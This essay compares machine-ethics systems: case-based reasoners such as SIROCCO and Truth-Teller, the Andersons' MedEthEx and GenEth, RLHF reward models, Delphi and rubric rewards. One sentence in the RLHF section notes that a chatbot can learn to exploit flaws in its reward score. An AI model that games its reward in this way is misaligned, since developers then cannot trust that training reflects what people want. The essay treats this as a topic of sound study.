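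Someone who still thinks precedents must work through rules can describe all this in terms of rules. The precedent's rule might be "disclose a danger to residents". On a standard view of the common law, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz helped to make precise, a later court may add exceptions to such a rule as long as the narrower rule still gives the original result in the original case. The court could therefore adopt "disclose, unless a judge has ordered silence", but not "disclose, unless the client wants secrecy", because the client in the precedent wanted secrecy.

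Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that this view and his own are equivalent, though he still prefers to describe courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. His proof leaves much less to dispute about whether precedent presupposes a rule. One can always state a rule that fits the decisions so far, but later cases may add exceptions that nobody has thought of.

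Courts are also free to ignore some precedents altogether. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) extends the formal work to questions of authority. For example, a decision of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the other way round. A precedent can also lose its force if a court with the power to do so overrules it, or if the court that set it was wrong to disregard an earlier binding precedent. Engineers, by contrast, have no higher board to appeal to if they think the Board got a case wrong.

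### What the model takes for granted

Horty's basic model starts with a list of factors, each permanently assigned to one side. Danger always favors disclosure, and a client's request always favors silence. A particularist like Dancy could accept the ranking as a record of past decisions, but would object to the assumption that each factor will always favor the same side. The model therefore relies on small generalizations, even though it needs no complete rule.

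The breadth of a factor also matters. If "danger" covers both a collapsing floor and a loose stair rail, a precedent about the floor would force an engineer to disclose the rail against the same client's wishes. Somebody could add "the danger is slight" as a factor for silence, or record degrees of danger, as HYPO did with disclosures of a trade secret. Either way, somebody has to answer Arras's question about which details matter before the logic can be applied.

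In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor use old hunting cases to try to explain why a factor matters. In *Pierson v Post*, a man was chasing a fox on open land when someone else killed it and carried it off. The pursuer lost his claim because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff earned his living by luring ducks to his own pond, and the defendant scared them away out of malice. The plaintiff won, although he hadn't possessed the ducks either. In *Young v Hitchens*, a commercial fisherman was closing his net when a competitor sped into the gap and caught the fish.

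These precedents don't settle the fishing case. The fisherman was earning his living, like the duck hunter, but he wasn't on his own land, and his opponent was earning a living too. HYPO could identify these differences, but Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that programs like it don't justify treating such differences as significant or insignificant.

They suggest looking at the social values behind the factors. Requiring possession keeps the law clear and discourages lawsuits, protecting landowners supports property rights, and protecting people's livelihoods encourages production. *Keeble* then shows that production and property together outweigh the value of avoiding lawsuits. The fisherman can argue that production is enough by itself. His competitor, who won the case, can reply that *Keeble* also depended on property, and that his own fishing was just as productive.

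Arguing about values is more useful than arguing about whether fish are like ducks. But values are also principles of a sort, and people may rank them differently. Bench-Capon and Sartor think that a dispute about which values the law should promote is no longer purely legal, and belongs to politics and general morality. An ethical dilemma starts with such a dispute. Engineers have a Code that puts public safety first, but Victor has to decide for himself how to weigh his client's trust against his income.

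## How does this differ from inducing a principle from expert cases?

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that could learn from ethicists how to weigh conflicting duties. MedEthEx (2006) does this for one medical dilemma by principle induction, learning a general rule from decided cases. GenEth (2014) helps ethicists induce principles for any kind of dilemma.

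Anderson, Anderson and Armen's first program, JEREMY, followed the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and the program did the arithmetic. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they gave up on this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which can sometimes override another. But when duties conflict, Ross tells people only to use their intuition, which lets them rationalize whatever they feel like doing. They meant MedEthEx to replace that advice with a definite procedure.

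### From six numbers to a rule

In MedEthEx's dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. An ethicist scores each action from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The ethicist also says which action is right.

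In one training case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer.

| | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Accepting his refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because a decision based on a false belief isn't fully autonomous. The right answer is to try again, so the program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again. It does the same for three other cases, always subtracting the wrong action from the right one:

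| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-standing religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumor | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, because he believes he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

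Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs and gives the program four examples of a wrong preference. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a rule that covers every example and raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule covers no negative examples. If the rule also stops covering a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

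MedEthEx learned four clauses this way, and one action is preferable to another if any of them holds. The names are only for convenience, and "any" replaces a minimum of −4, which is the lowest difference possible:

| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | any | any | at least 3 | Antibiotic |
| Low stakes | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Virus medicine |
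| Harm | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | Chemotherapy |
| Large benefit | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | Surgery |

For this dilemma, Anderson and colleagues translate the rule to mean that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to benefit the patient.

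Suppose a patient refuses a flu vaccine because he wrongly believes it causes flu. The vaccine would probably spare him some harm but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. Trying again scores (+1, 0, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−1, 0, +1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (+2, 0, −2), which satisfies the harm clause. The reverse difference, (−2, 0, +2), satisfies no clause, so the verdict is to try again.

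The harm clause comes from comparing two cases, as a casuist would. The cancer patient's case has the same scores for benefit and autonomy as the virus patient's, and differs only in that refusing treatment would harm him. Harm must therefore explain why the answers differ. But the program drops benefit from the clause, although the cancer patient also stood to lose some benefit. A clause that required both harm and lost benefit would fit the four training cases equally well, and would leave the flu vaccine case undecided. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would fit, and that their program is biased toward constraining as few duties as possible.

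### How much the four cases settle

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule learned from four of them also gives the correct answer in the other 14, according to a standard book on medical decisions and the project's own ethicist.

Most of this success doesn't require a learned rule. If a worker must accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, she must also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight of the 14 cases. Similar reasoning from the other training cases settles four more. This is how precedents work in the stricter version of Horty's model. The program had to go beyond the precedents in only two cases, including the flu vaccine, where an imperfectly autonomous refusal would cause harm but no loss of benefit. The rule is right about both, but two cases are a small test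 of whether it generalizes.

A simpler learner would give each duty a weight and add up the scores, but no set of weights fits the training cases. Let $w_h$, $w_b$ and $w_a$ be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy and antibiotic cases respectively require

$$w_h + w_b > w_a \quad \text{and} \quad 4(w_h + w_b) < 3w_a,$$

which cannot both be true. Like Truth-Teller's strength rule, MedEthEx's rule therefore has no weights. The failure of weights depends partly on the scale, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, suitable weights would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

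### How GenEth adds new considerations

MedEthEx starts with a fixed list of duties, whereas GenEth starts with none and builds the list as an ethicist enters cases. In the main example from Anderson and Anderson (2014), a car's automated control must decide whether to take over from the driver. The first two cases involve preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the third, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, so the ethicist adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm. The fourth, with a bale of hay on the road and a vehicle close behind, requires a wider range of scores for harm and collisions.

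New considerations can also come from contradictions. Suppose another ethicist enters the case of a cancer patient with exactly the same scores as the one above, but says that the worker should accept his refusal. No rule can fit both cases. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't show, and GenEth requires the ethicist to add a new feature or a finer degree of an existing one, much as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent. For example, the second patient may have already refused five times, and asking again would distress him.

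GenEth can also learn a rule that gives conflicting answers in cases it hasn't seen. After six driving cases, an action is preferable under one clause of its rule if it is better at staying in lane, and under another if it is better at preventing a collision. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a fallen tree and the automated control would steer her back toward it, taking control is preferable under the lane clause, but leaving her alone is preferable under the collision clause. The Andersons guarantee consistency only for the training cases, and they acknowledge that a rule based on so few cases is incomplete and that more would refine it.

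### The test against ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with the ones GenEth's learned rules produced. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. The Andersons call the test an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent.

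That figure is less impressive than it looks. About 60 percent of the questions came from the cases used to learn the rules. Each dilemma has only two possible actions, so guessing would succeed about half the time. One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the system every time, while the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

A majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system in every dilemma, which Anderson and Anderson take to show a consensus. But their totals imply that two ethicists dissented in six of the 28 dilemmas. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outsiders must have split evenly in all six. The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma.

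The Andersons expect the result to improve if the questions are reworded to bring out the relevant features. It probably would, but the rewording would also make the test easier, because noticing which features matter is a large part of ethical judgment. The encoding of SIROCCO's test cases raised a similar problem.

### What each approach does with a case

| | Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | MedEthEx and GenEth |
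|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Descriptions of cases, and in SIROCCO their links to code provisions | A learned rule, along with the cases behind it |
| A case that contradicts another | Both cases stay, and the reader weighs them | The ethicist changes a verdict or finds a difference |
| Verdict | None | The preferable action, if the rule picks one |
| What the explanation cites | Reasons in the two cases, or provisions and past opinions | The duties compared, the clause that applied and its source cases |
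| A new kind of consideration | Somebody extends the vocabulary or encodes a new opinion | In GenEth, the ethicist adds a feature and the program relearns the rule |
| Encoding by hand | A network of people, actions and reasons, or an ordered list of facts | A few numbers for each action, and a verdict for each training case |

The Andersons' programs need less encoding, but each number requires more judgment. In one of MedEthEx's training cases, a man with a growth on his face is resigned to being an outcast and refuses surgery, and his doctor thinks depression explains the refusal. If the doctor is wrong and the man has simply made peace with his appearance, accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1. That one change reverses the verdict, so most of the ethical judgment goes into choosing the number. SIROCCO's encoder would only have to record facts such as the man's refusal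 and his doctor's suspicion of depression.

*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making in the Health-Care Sector* describes a later hospital system whose designers considered casuistry among other approaches. They chose general principles because these provide factors that are common to many types of case and easier to turn into machine-readable values.

GenEth's explanations are more direct than SIROCCO's. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the system can state how two options compared on each ethical feature and then cite its principle to justify the choice. It can also trace a clause back to the cases that produced it, but these may be poor analogies for the new case. For the flu vaccine, the relevant clause came from the dying man who refused chemotherapy. The patient who refused medicine for a virus is more similar,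 since he too believed something false about a safe treatment, and the right answer in his case was to accept his decision. A nurse who saw both cases would understand that the answer depends on how much harm flu is likely to do, which she might not consider if she saw only the clause and its source.

### The argument for principles

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) begins its case for principles with machines that have to act. Even a robot's choice to stay awake instead of sleeping has slight ethical significance, because staying awake uses energy and shortens its working life. Nobody could list every such choice along with the right answer, so the Andersons conclude that a machine needs a rule that defines the preferable action (an intensional definition) instead of a definition by examples like SIROCCO's (an extensional one). A car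 also can't wait for its passenger to read past opinions before it acts.

The Andersons also expect principles to make decisions consistent and to yield verdicts on cases nobody has judged. They believe machine learning can discover principles that ethicists haven't stated. As far as they knew, nobody had stated MedEthEx's principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments.

The argument about machines that act is convincing, but it doesn't apply to Truth-Teller or SIROCCO, which advise people who have time to think. A defender of case comparison can accept much of the rest. Precedents also require consistency and decide many unseen cases, including 12 of MedEthEx's 14. Where a learned rule goes further, its answer is a guess that depends on the program's preference for short clauses, and the flu patient might reasonably want to know that before the nurse tries again. The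 rule also leaves out anything that nobody scored, such as whether he has already heard the same explanation from three other nurses.

Discovery is the strongest of the three claims. A short principle is easy to criticise, whereas an assumption that runs through fifty comparisons may go unnoticed. Someone who reads that "any" harm justifies challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous can ask whether a mild headache is enough. But that objection relies on a case, and the Andersons' method lets a new case overturn the principle. They describe their method as moving back and forth between cases and principles, an approach they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In practice the disagreement is mainly about whether to write down the current principle and let a machine act on it.

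### Can anyone trust the experts' intuitions?

Hooker and Kim raise a more basic objection in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. The Andersons' system learns from ethicists' intuitions about cases, but an intuition isn't an argument, and irrelevant details of a situation can influence it. Hooker and Kim add that professional ethicists' intuitions don't differ significantly from other people's. If decisions are automated to avoid human error, it seems odd to train the machine on human intuitions.

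They direct this criticism only at the Andersons, but it applies to case-based programs too. SIROCCO's suggestions depend on what the members of an engineering board thought relevant, and Truth-Teller's comparisons depend on somebody's judgment that Victor owes his client a high degree of trust.

One of their examples shows how much depends on such judgments. A patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system must decide whether to notify her overseer. The Andersons score notifying as a violation of her autonomy, so they conclude that the system should not notify. Hooker and Kim deny that it is a violation, because notifying the overseer doesn't prevent the patient from doing what she plans. They seem right that the score needs an argument, though many patients would feel that a machine that reports them doesn't respect their decisions.

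Hooker and Kim also object that the system would have to give autonomy an enormous score to stop a company from sending an innocent manager to prison for the benefit of ten thousand shareholders. This objection is less convincing, because the learned rules don't add up scores. MedEthEx's full-autonomy clause sets no limit on how much benefit the other action may offer.

Their evidence about ethicists was also indirect. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite studied whether ethicists' behavior matches their beliefs and did not study ethicists' intuitions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite more direct studies, in which ethicists' judgments about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as those of laypeople. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an ethicist's quick verdict as data.

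Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that relying on experts is also unnecessary. To find out whether experts' intuitions are reliable, somebody would have to check them against independently justified principles, and a machine could use those principles from the start. One principle Hooker and Kim suggest is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everybody with the same reasons acted the same way. A thief who takes a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everybody did the same.

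This probably doesn't avoid intuition. The example of the innocent manager persuades readers because they already think framing her is wrong, which is an intuition about a case. A person also has to identify the thief's real reasons before applying the test, and judge what he could rationally believe about shops. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson say they don't try to defend their chosen principles in detail.

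The objection applies less to the Board's opinions than to bare verdicts, because the opinions include reasons that a reader can check. An engineer can see that the Board distinguished the house inspection case on a weak ground, but a row of integers gives her no reasoning to examine. The Board could still be biased, since people can write good reasons for a conclusion they reached badly, and the seven members probably share many of their profession's assumptions.

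Hooker and Kim's last objection is that the Andersons' system has no way to handle cases where ethicists disagree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons reply that humans should stay in the loop in such cases. They also think people will agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. The even splits in their own test suggest that disagreement may be fairly common. A health-care worker can take over a hard decision from MedEthEx, but the driver heading for a fallen tree may have no time to do so. Hooker and Kim also point out that if a machine makes no choice, that is still a choice.

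## How does this differ from training a reward model on preferences?

MedEthEx learned a rule with four clauses, so a nurse who disagrees with its advice can find the clause responsible. A reward model also learns from human judgments, but it stores what it learns as numerical weights in a neural network, often billions of them, and nobody can read a principle off those weights. Developers accept this because they can't write down exactly what makes a chatbot's answer good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique to problems of this kind, where people recognise what they want more easily than they can specify it.

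### From choices to scores

Suppose Engineer A asks a chatbot whether to tell the tenants that their building is unsafe. The chatbot produces answer $a$, which advises him to warn them, and answer $b$, which advises him to keep the attorney's secret. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads both and chooses one. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of such choices, on many kinds of questions, and train a reward model to predict them.

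They usually start from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, and change its last step so that it outputs a single number for each answer. If the scores are $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the predicted probability that an annotator will choose $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same probability as scores of 101.2 and 100.2. Both pairs differ by 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73.

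Training compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. The loss, a penalty for predicting badly, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the annotator chose $a$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If she chose $b$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training adjusts the weights more, to bring the two scores closer together.

Now suppose a hundred annotators judge this pair, and 60 choose $a$ while 40 choose $b$. If $d$ is the difference between the scores, the average loss is

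$$L(d) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. The best-fitting difference is therefore $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

That number summarises the vote accurately, but the record no longer shows why the annotators disagreed. The 40 may have thought a legal duty of confidentiality came first, or they may just have found answer $a$ too long. Sixty weak preferences against 40 strong ones would also produce 0.41. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

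Scores also put every answer on one scale, whereas HYPO leaves some pairs of precedents unranked. Suppose a third answer advises Engineer A to tell the authorities but not the tenants, and three annotators rank the options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Warn the tenants | Tell only the authorities | Stay silent |
| Annotator 2 | Tell only the authorities | Stay silent | Warn the tenants |
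| Annotator 3 | Stay silent | Warn the tenants | Tell only the authorities |

The annotators prefer warning the tenants to telling only the authorities by two votes to one. They prefer telling only the authorities to silence, and silence to warning the tenants, by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the annotators had been indifferent.

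### How the score steers a language model

Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, because the score only approximates what people want and the chatbot can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

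Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. The term $Z_x$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

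Suppose the original chatbot gives Engineer A answers $a$ and $b$ equally often, and $a$ scores 0.41 higher than $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the new chatbot gives answer $a$ 60 percent of the time, which matches the annotators' vote. With $\beta = 10$, it gives answer $a$ about 98 percent of the time, and Engineer A has no way of knowing that 40 of the hundred annotators disagreed.

### What happens to a decided case

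The Board's opinion on Case 90-5 contains the facts, the code provisions, two precedents and an argument, whereas an annotator who judges the same problem contributes one choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to improve preference data, calls it a fundamental flaw that such data include the two answers but not which difference between them led to the annotator's choice. If she chooses answer $a$, which has both better advice and neater headings, the data don't show whether she chose it for the advice or the headings.

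Having many comparisons partly makes up for this. If answers that take danger seriously win in thousands of pairs, some with neat headings and some without, the reward model can learn to favor attention to danger. It has to learn from many unexplained choices what the Board would explain once. This works best for considerations that come up often, and the exception in provision II.1.c probably doesn't.

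The judges also differ in authority, since a professional society appointed the Board but nobody appointed the annotators to decide anything on behalf of tenants or engineers. The annotators' choices are good evidence about which answers people like, and that is what matters for much of what chatbots do, such as planning a holiday or rewriting a letter. Those choices are weaker evidence about whether an engineer may keep a structural defect secret.

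SIROCCO can show Engineer A both the site representative case and the link that led to it. In a reward model, every comparison slightly changes the same shared weights, so developers can't normally say which annotators' choices produced a particular score. This also makes errors harder to correct. Someone who finds a bad link in SIROCCO can delete it without changing the other cases, but a developer who finds a bad score in a reward model has to add comparisons, retrain the model, and check whether other scores have changed for the worse.

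A reward model covers far more problems than SIROCCO. It reads ordinary text, so Engineer A could paste in his contract, the attorney's emails and his inspection report without deciding which facts matter, and nobody would have to encode them by hand. It can also score advice on problems that no ethics board has considered, such as whether an engineer may coach her daughter's soccer team against one that her client sponsors. These advantages explain much of why reward models are widely used and SIROCCO is not. However, the standard reward model gives a score even when nothing in its training resembled the problem, while SIROCCO's metarules sometimes make it decline to give advice.

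### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn moral judgment from a crowd is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Like a reward model, it compresses a huge number of judgments into a neural network's weights. It is not a reward model, though, because it answers in words such as "it's rude" and learned mostly from labels on single situations.

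In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mainly by educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi handles small changes of context well. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Truth-Teller would need somebody to draw a new network for each of these cases.

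On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8 percent of the time. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) scored 60.2 and 79.5 percent. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label. When Jiang and colleagues put some labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8 percent, so much of the gap came from its lack of examples of how this crowd answers. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the examples.

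Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements that particular groups have particular human rights. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3 percent of them overall, and with about 6 percent of those about economic groups such as poor and homeless people, its worst result. When the statements said that people *should* have the rights, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 percent. The drop makes some sense, since poor people are often denied rights that they ought to have, but a user asking about rights would probably not expect the wording to matter. Delphi also judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

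The public found stranger errors through Delphi's website, which had received more than four million queries by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues revised their first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend \$15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend \$15,000 or \$15 million, and wasteful to spend \$15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

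To repair Delphi, Jiang and colleagues collected queries it had got wrong, asked crowdworkers to judge them, and retrained the model. Failures on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent, but nobody could remove the remaining failures by overruling an individual precedent. The researchers also built a version that checks Delphi's predictions against ten written moral principles, which restores some of what learning from examples had left out.

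Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to training models on people's moral judgments at all. When visitors to a livestock fair guess the weight of an ox, their average guess can come very close, because the ox has a weight and people's errors tend to cancel. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error. Averaging tends to reproduce the majority's view, and majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people. They call a moral model learned from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because the people affected can't debate its verdicts. No one is clearly accountable for those verdicts either. Each crowdworker could defend her own judgments, but the model combines them into new ones that no worker made.

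Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what its participants would say without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues answer that a machine that outputs "it's okay" is prescribing, whatever its designers intended. A clearer label would partly meet this objection, since few people would mistake the prediction "most American crowdworkers would call this okay" for a ruling. It would also make the model's limits more obvious. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the critique, points out that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it.

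The objection to averaging applies to experts too, since seven engineers can agree and be wrong. The complaint about debate is a stronger objection to Delphi, because a judgment like "it's rude" gives no argument that someone who disagrees could dispute. An engineer who thinks the Board misused a precedent can write an article explaining the mistake.

### How much do annotators agree?

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the standard procedure assumes that annotators have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling their answers recovers the truth when they disagree. Most criticism has concerned pooling, but the first two assumptions can also fail. Someone who has never thought about engineers and confidentiality may pick an answer only because the task requires one, and her choice then looks the same in the data as a considered judgment.

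One small study suggests that this could be common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent), though with so few comparisons the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The pairs tested how well a chatbot used its memory of a user, and people may hold steadier views about hiding a dangerous defect. Still, if annotators change their own choices this often, some of the disagreement between them is probably noise as well.

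*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators may disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they have different values, and not only by mistake. Dataset builders often remove the cases annotators disagree on. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged outputs against explicit written criteria, and the researchers still dropped 15 percent of the samples because the students could not agree. Dropping these cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but in ethics it would also remove many of the hard cases, where people most need advice.

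Some newer reward models keep more of the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model on the proportions of annotators who chose each answer, and the model predicts a spread as well as a score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses quality grades from six human experts for part of its data, and its model learns a probability for each possible grade. A developer could use a wide spread as a warning that people disagree about an answer. This would help Engineer A, although he would still not learn that the disagreement was about confidentiality.

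### What do the scores actually reward?

A reward model can predict its annotators' preferences well for the wrong reasons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether reward models would follow a user's stated values and style preferences. When the two conflicted, the models consistently favored the answer with the preferred style over the one with the preferred values. They also leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which many people do not share. A reward model could therefore score bad advice to Engineer A above good advice because of its tone.

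Christian and colleagues found an influence on reward models that does not come from annotators. They built on *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

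To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, using identical data and settings but different underlying language models. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The researchers needed about 100,000 or more comparisons to reduce it substantially, and even then models built on a third family, Qwen, remained different. The underlying language models had the same leanings, so the scores partly reflect the text those models learned from before any annotator compared two answers.

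One-word answers are very different from ethical advice, and the models that Christian and colleagues trained were small, so a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" might not affect what a chatbot tells Engineer A. A developer would have to test the chatbot to find out, because the influence would not be visible in the preference data or the annotators' instructions. SIROCCO's encoders also bring their own assumptions, but another engineer can read what they wrote and compare it with the Board's opinion.

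### Reward models that give reasons

Some reward models, called generative reward models, are now language models that read two answers, explain how they compare, and then pick one. Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on standard tests. Readers can dispute their explanations, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model chose the answer for that reason.

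Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own criteria and each criterion has a weight. A rubric for Engineer A's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises him to warn the tenants | 5 |
| Explains the exception to confidentiality | 3 |
| Suggests a lawyer who doesn't work for the owner | 2 |

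An answer that meets the first and third criteria would earn 7 points out of 10, and anyone could see where it lost the other three. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says the main attraction of rubrics is that explicit criteria make the training signal easier to interpret. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics also let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions with no checkable answer.

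A rubric is much closer to the Board's Code than a bare choice is, but it brings back the weights that Truth-Teller and MedEthEx avoid. An answer that explains the exception and suggests a lawyer, but never tells Engineer A to warn anybody, would still earn half the points, though the Board would consider that advice unethical. Somebody could make the warning a requirement instead, but would first have to recognise that it outranks everything else on the list, which is the sort of thing the Board explains in its opinions.

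It also matters who writes and applies the criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turn to subject-matter experts. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses language models as judges. Four of them graded 2,400 legal answers, and swapping the judges left 91.7 percent of the resulting preferences unchanged. The judges agreed much less about whether answers were faithful to their sources. Their raw agreement was 84.3 percent, but chance alone would have given 74.7 percent. Four language models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

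Language models can write reasons for their moral verdicts, but many tests still don't ask for them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, while only 33 asked for a justification. A model that reaches the Board's conclusion about the tenants by misreading the Code would pass many of these tests.

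### Experts or crowds, cases or scores

People who compare SIROCCO with a reward model often run two differences together. One is who makes the judgments, and the other is what the system keeps of them. Either can change without the other:

| | The system keeps the cases | The system keeps learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts judge** | SIROCCO | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, for its expert-graded data |
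| **The public judges** | The case repositories that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose | Delphi, in the form of verdicts, and many reward models |

The objections to reward models also concern either who judges or whether advice can be traced to a decision. Talat and colleagues worry about prejudiced majorities, and replacing the crowd with an ethics board might reduce that problem. If the Board's seven members spent a year choosing between pairs of answers, the resulting scores would have more authority than a crowd's, but an engineer still couldn't find the decision behind the advice he received. With a repository of cases judged by the public, he could look up the closest case and see how people had voted, but the voters might know nothing about buildings.

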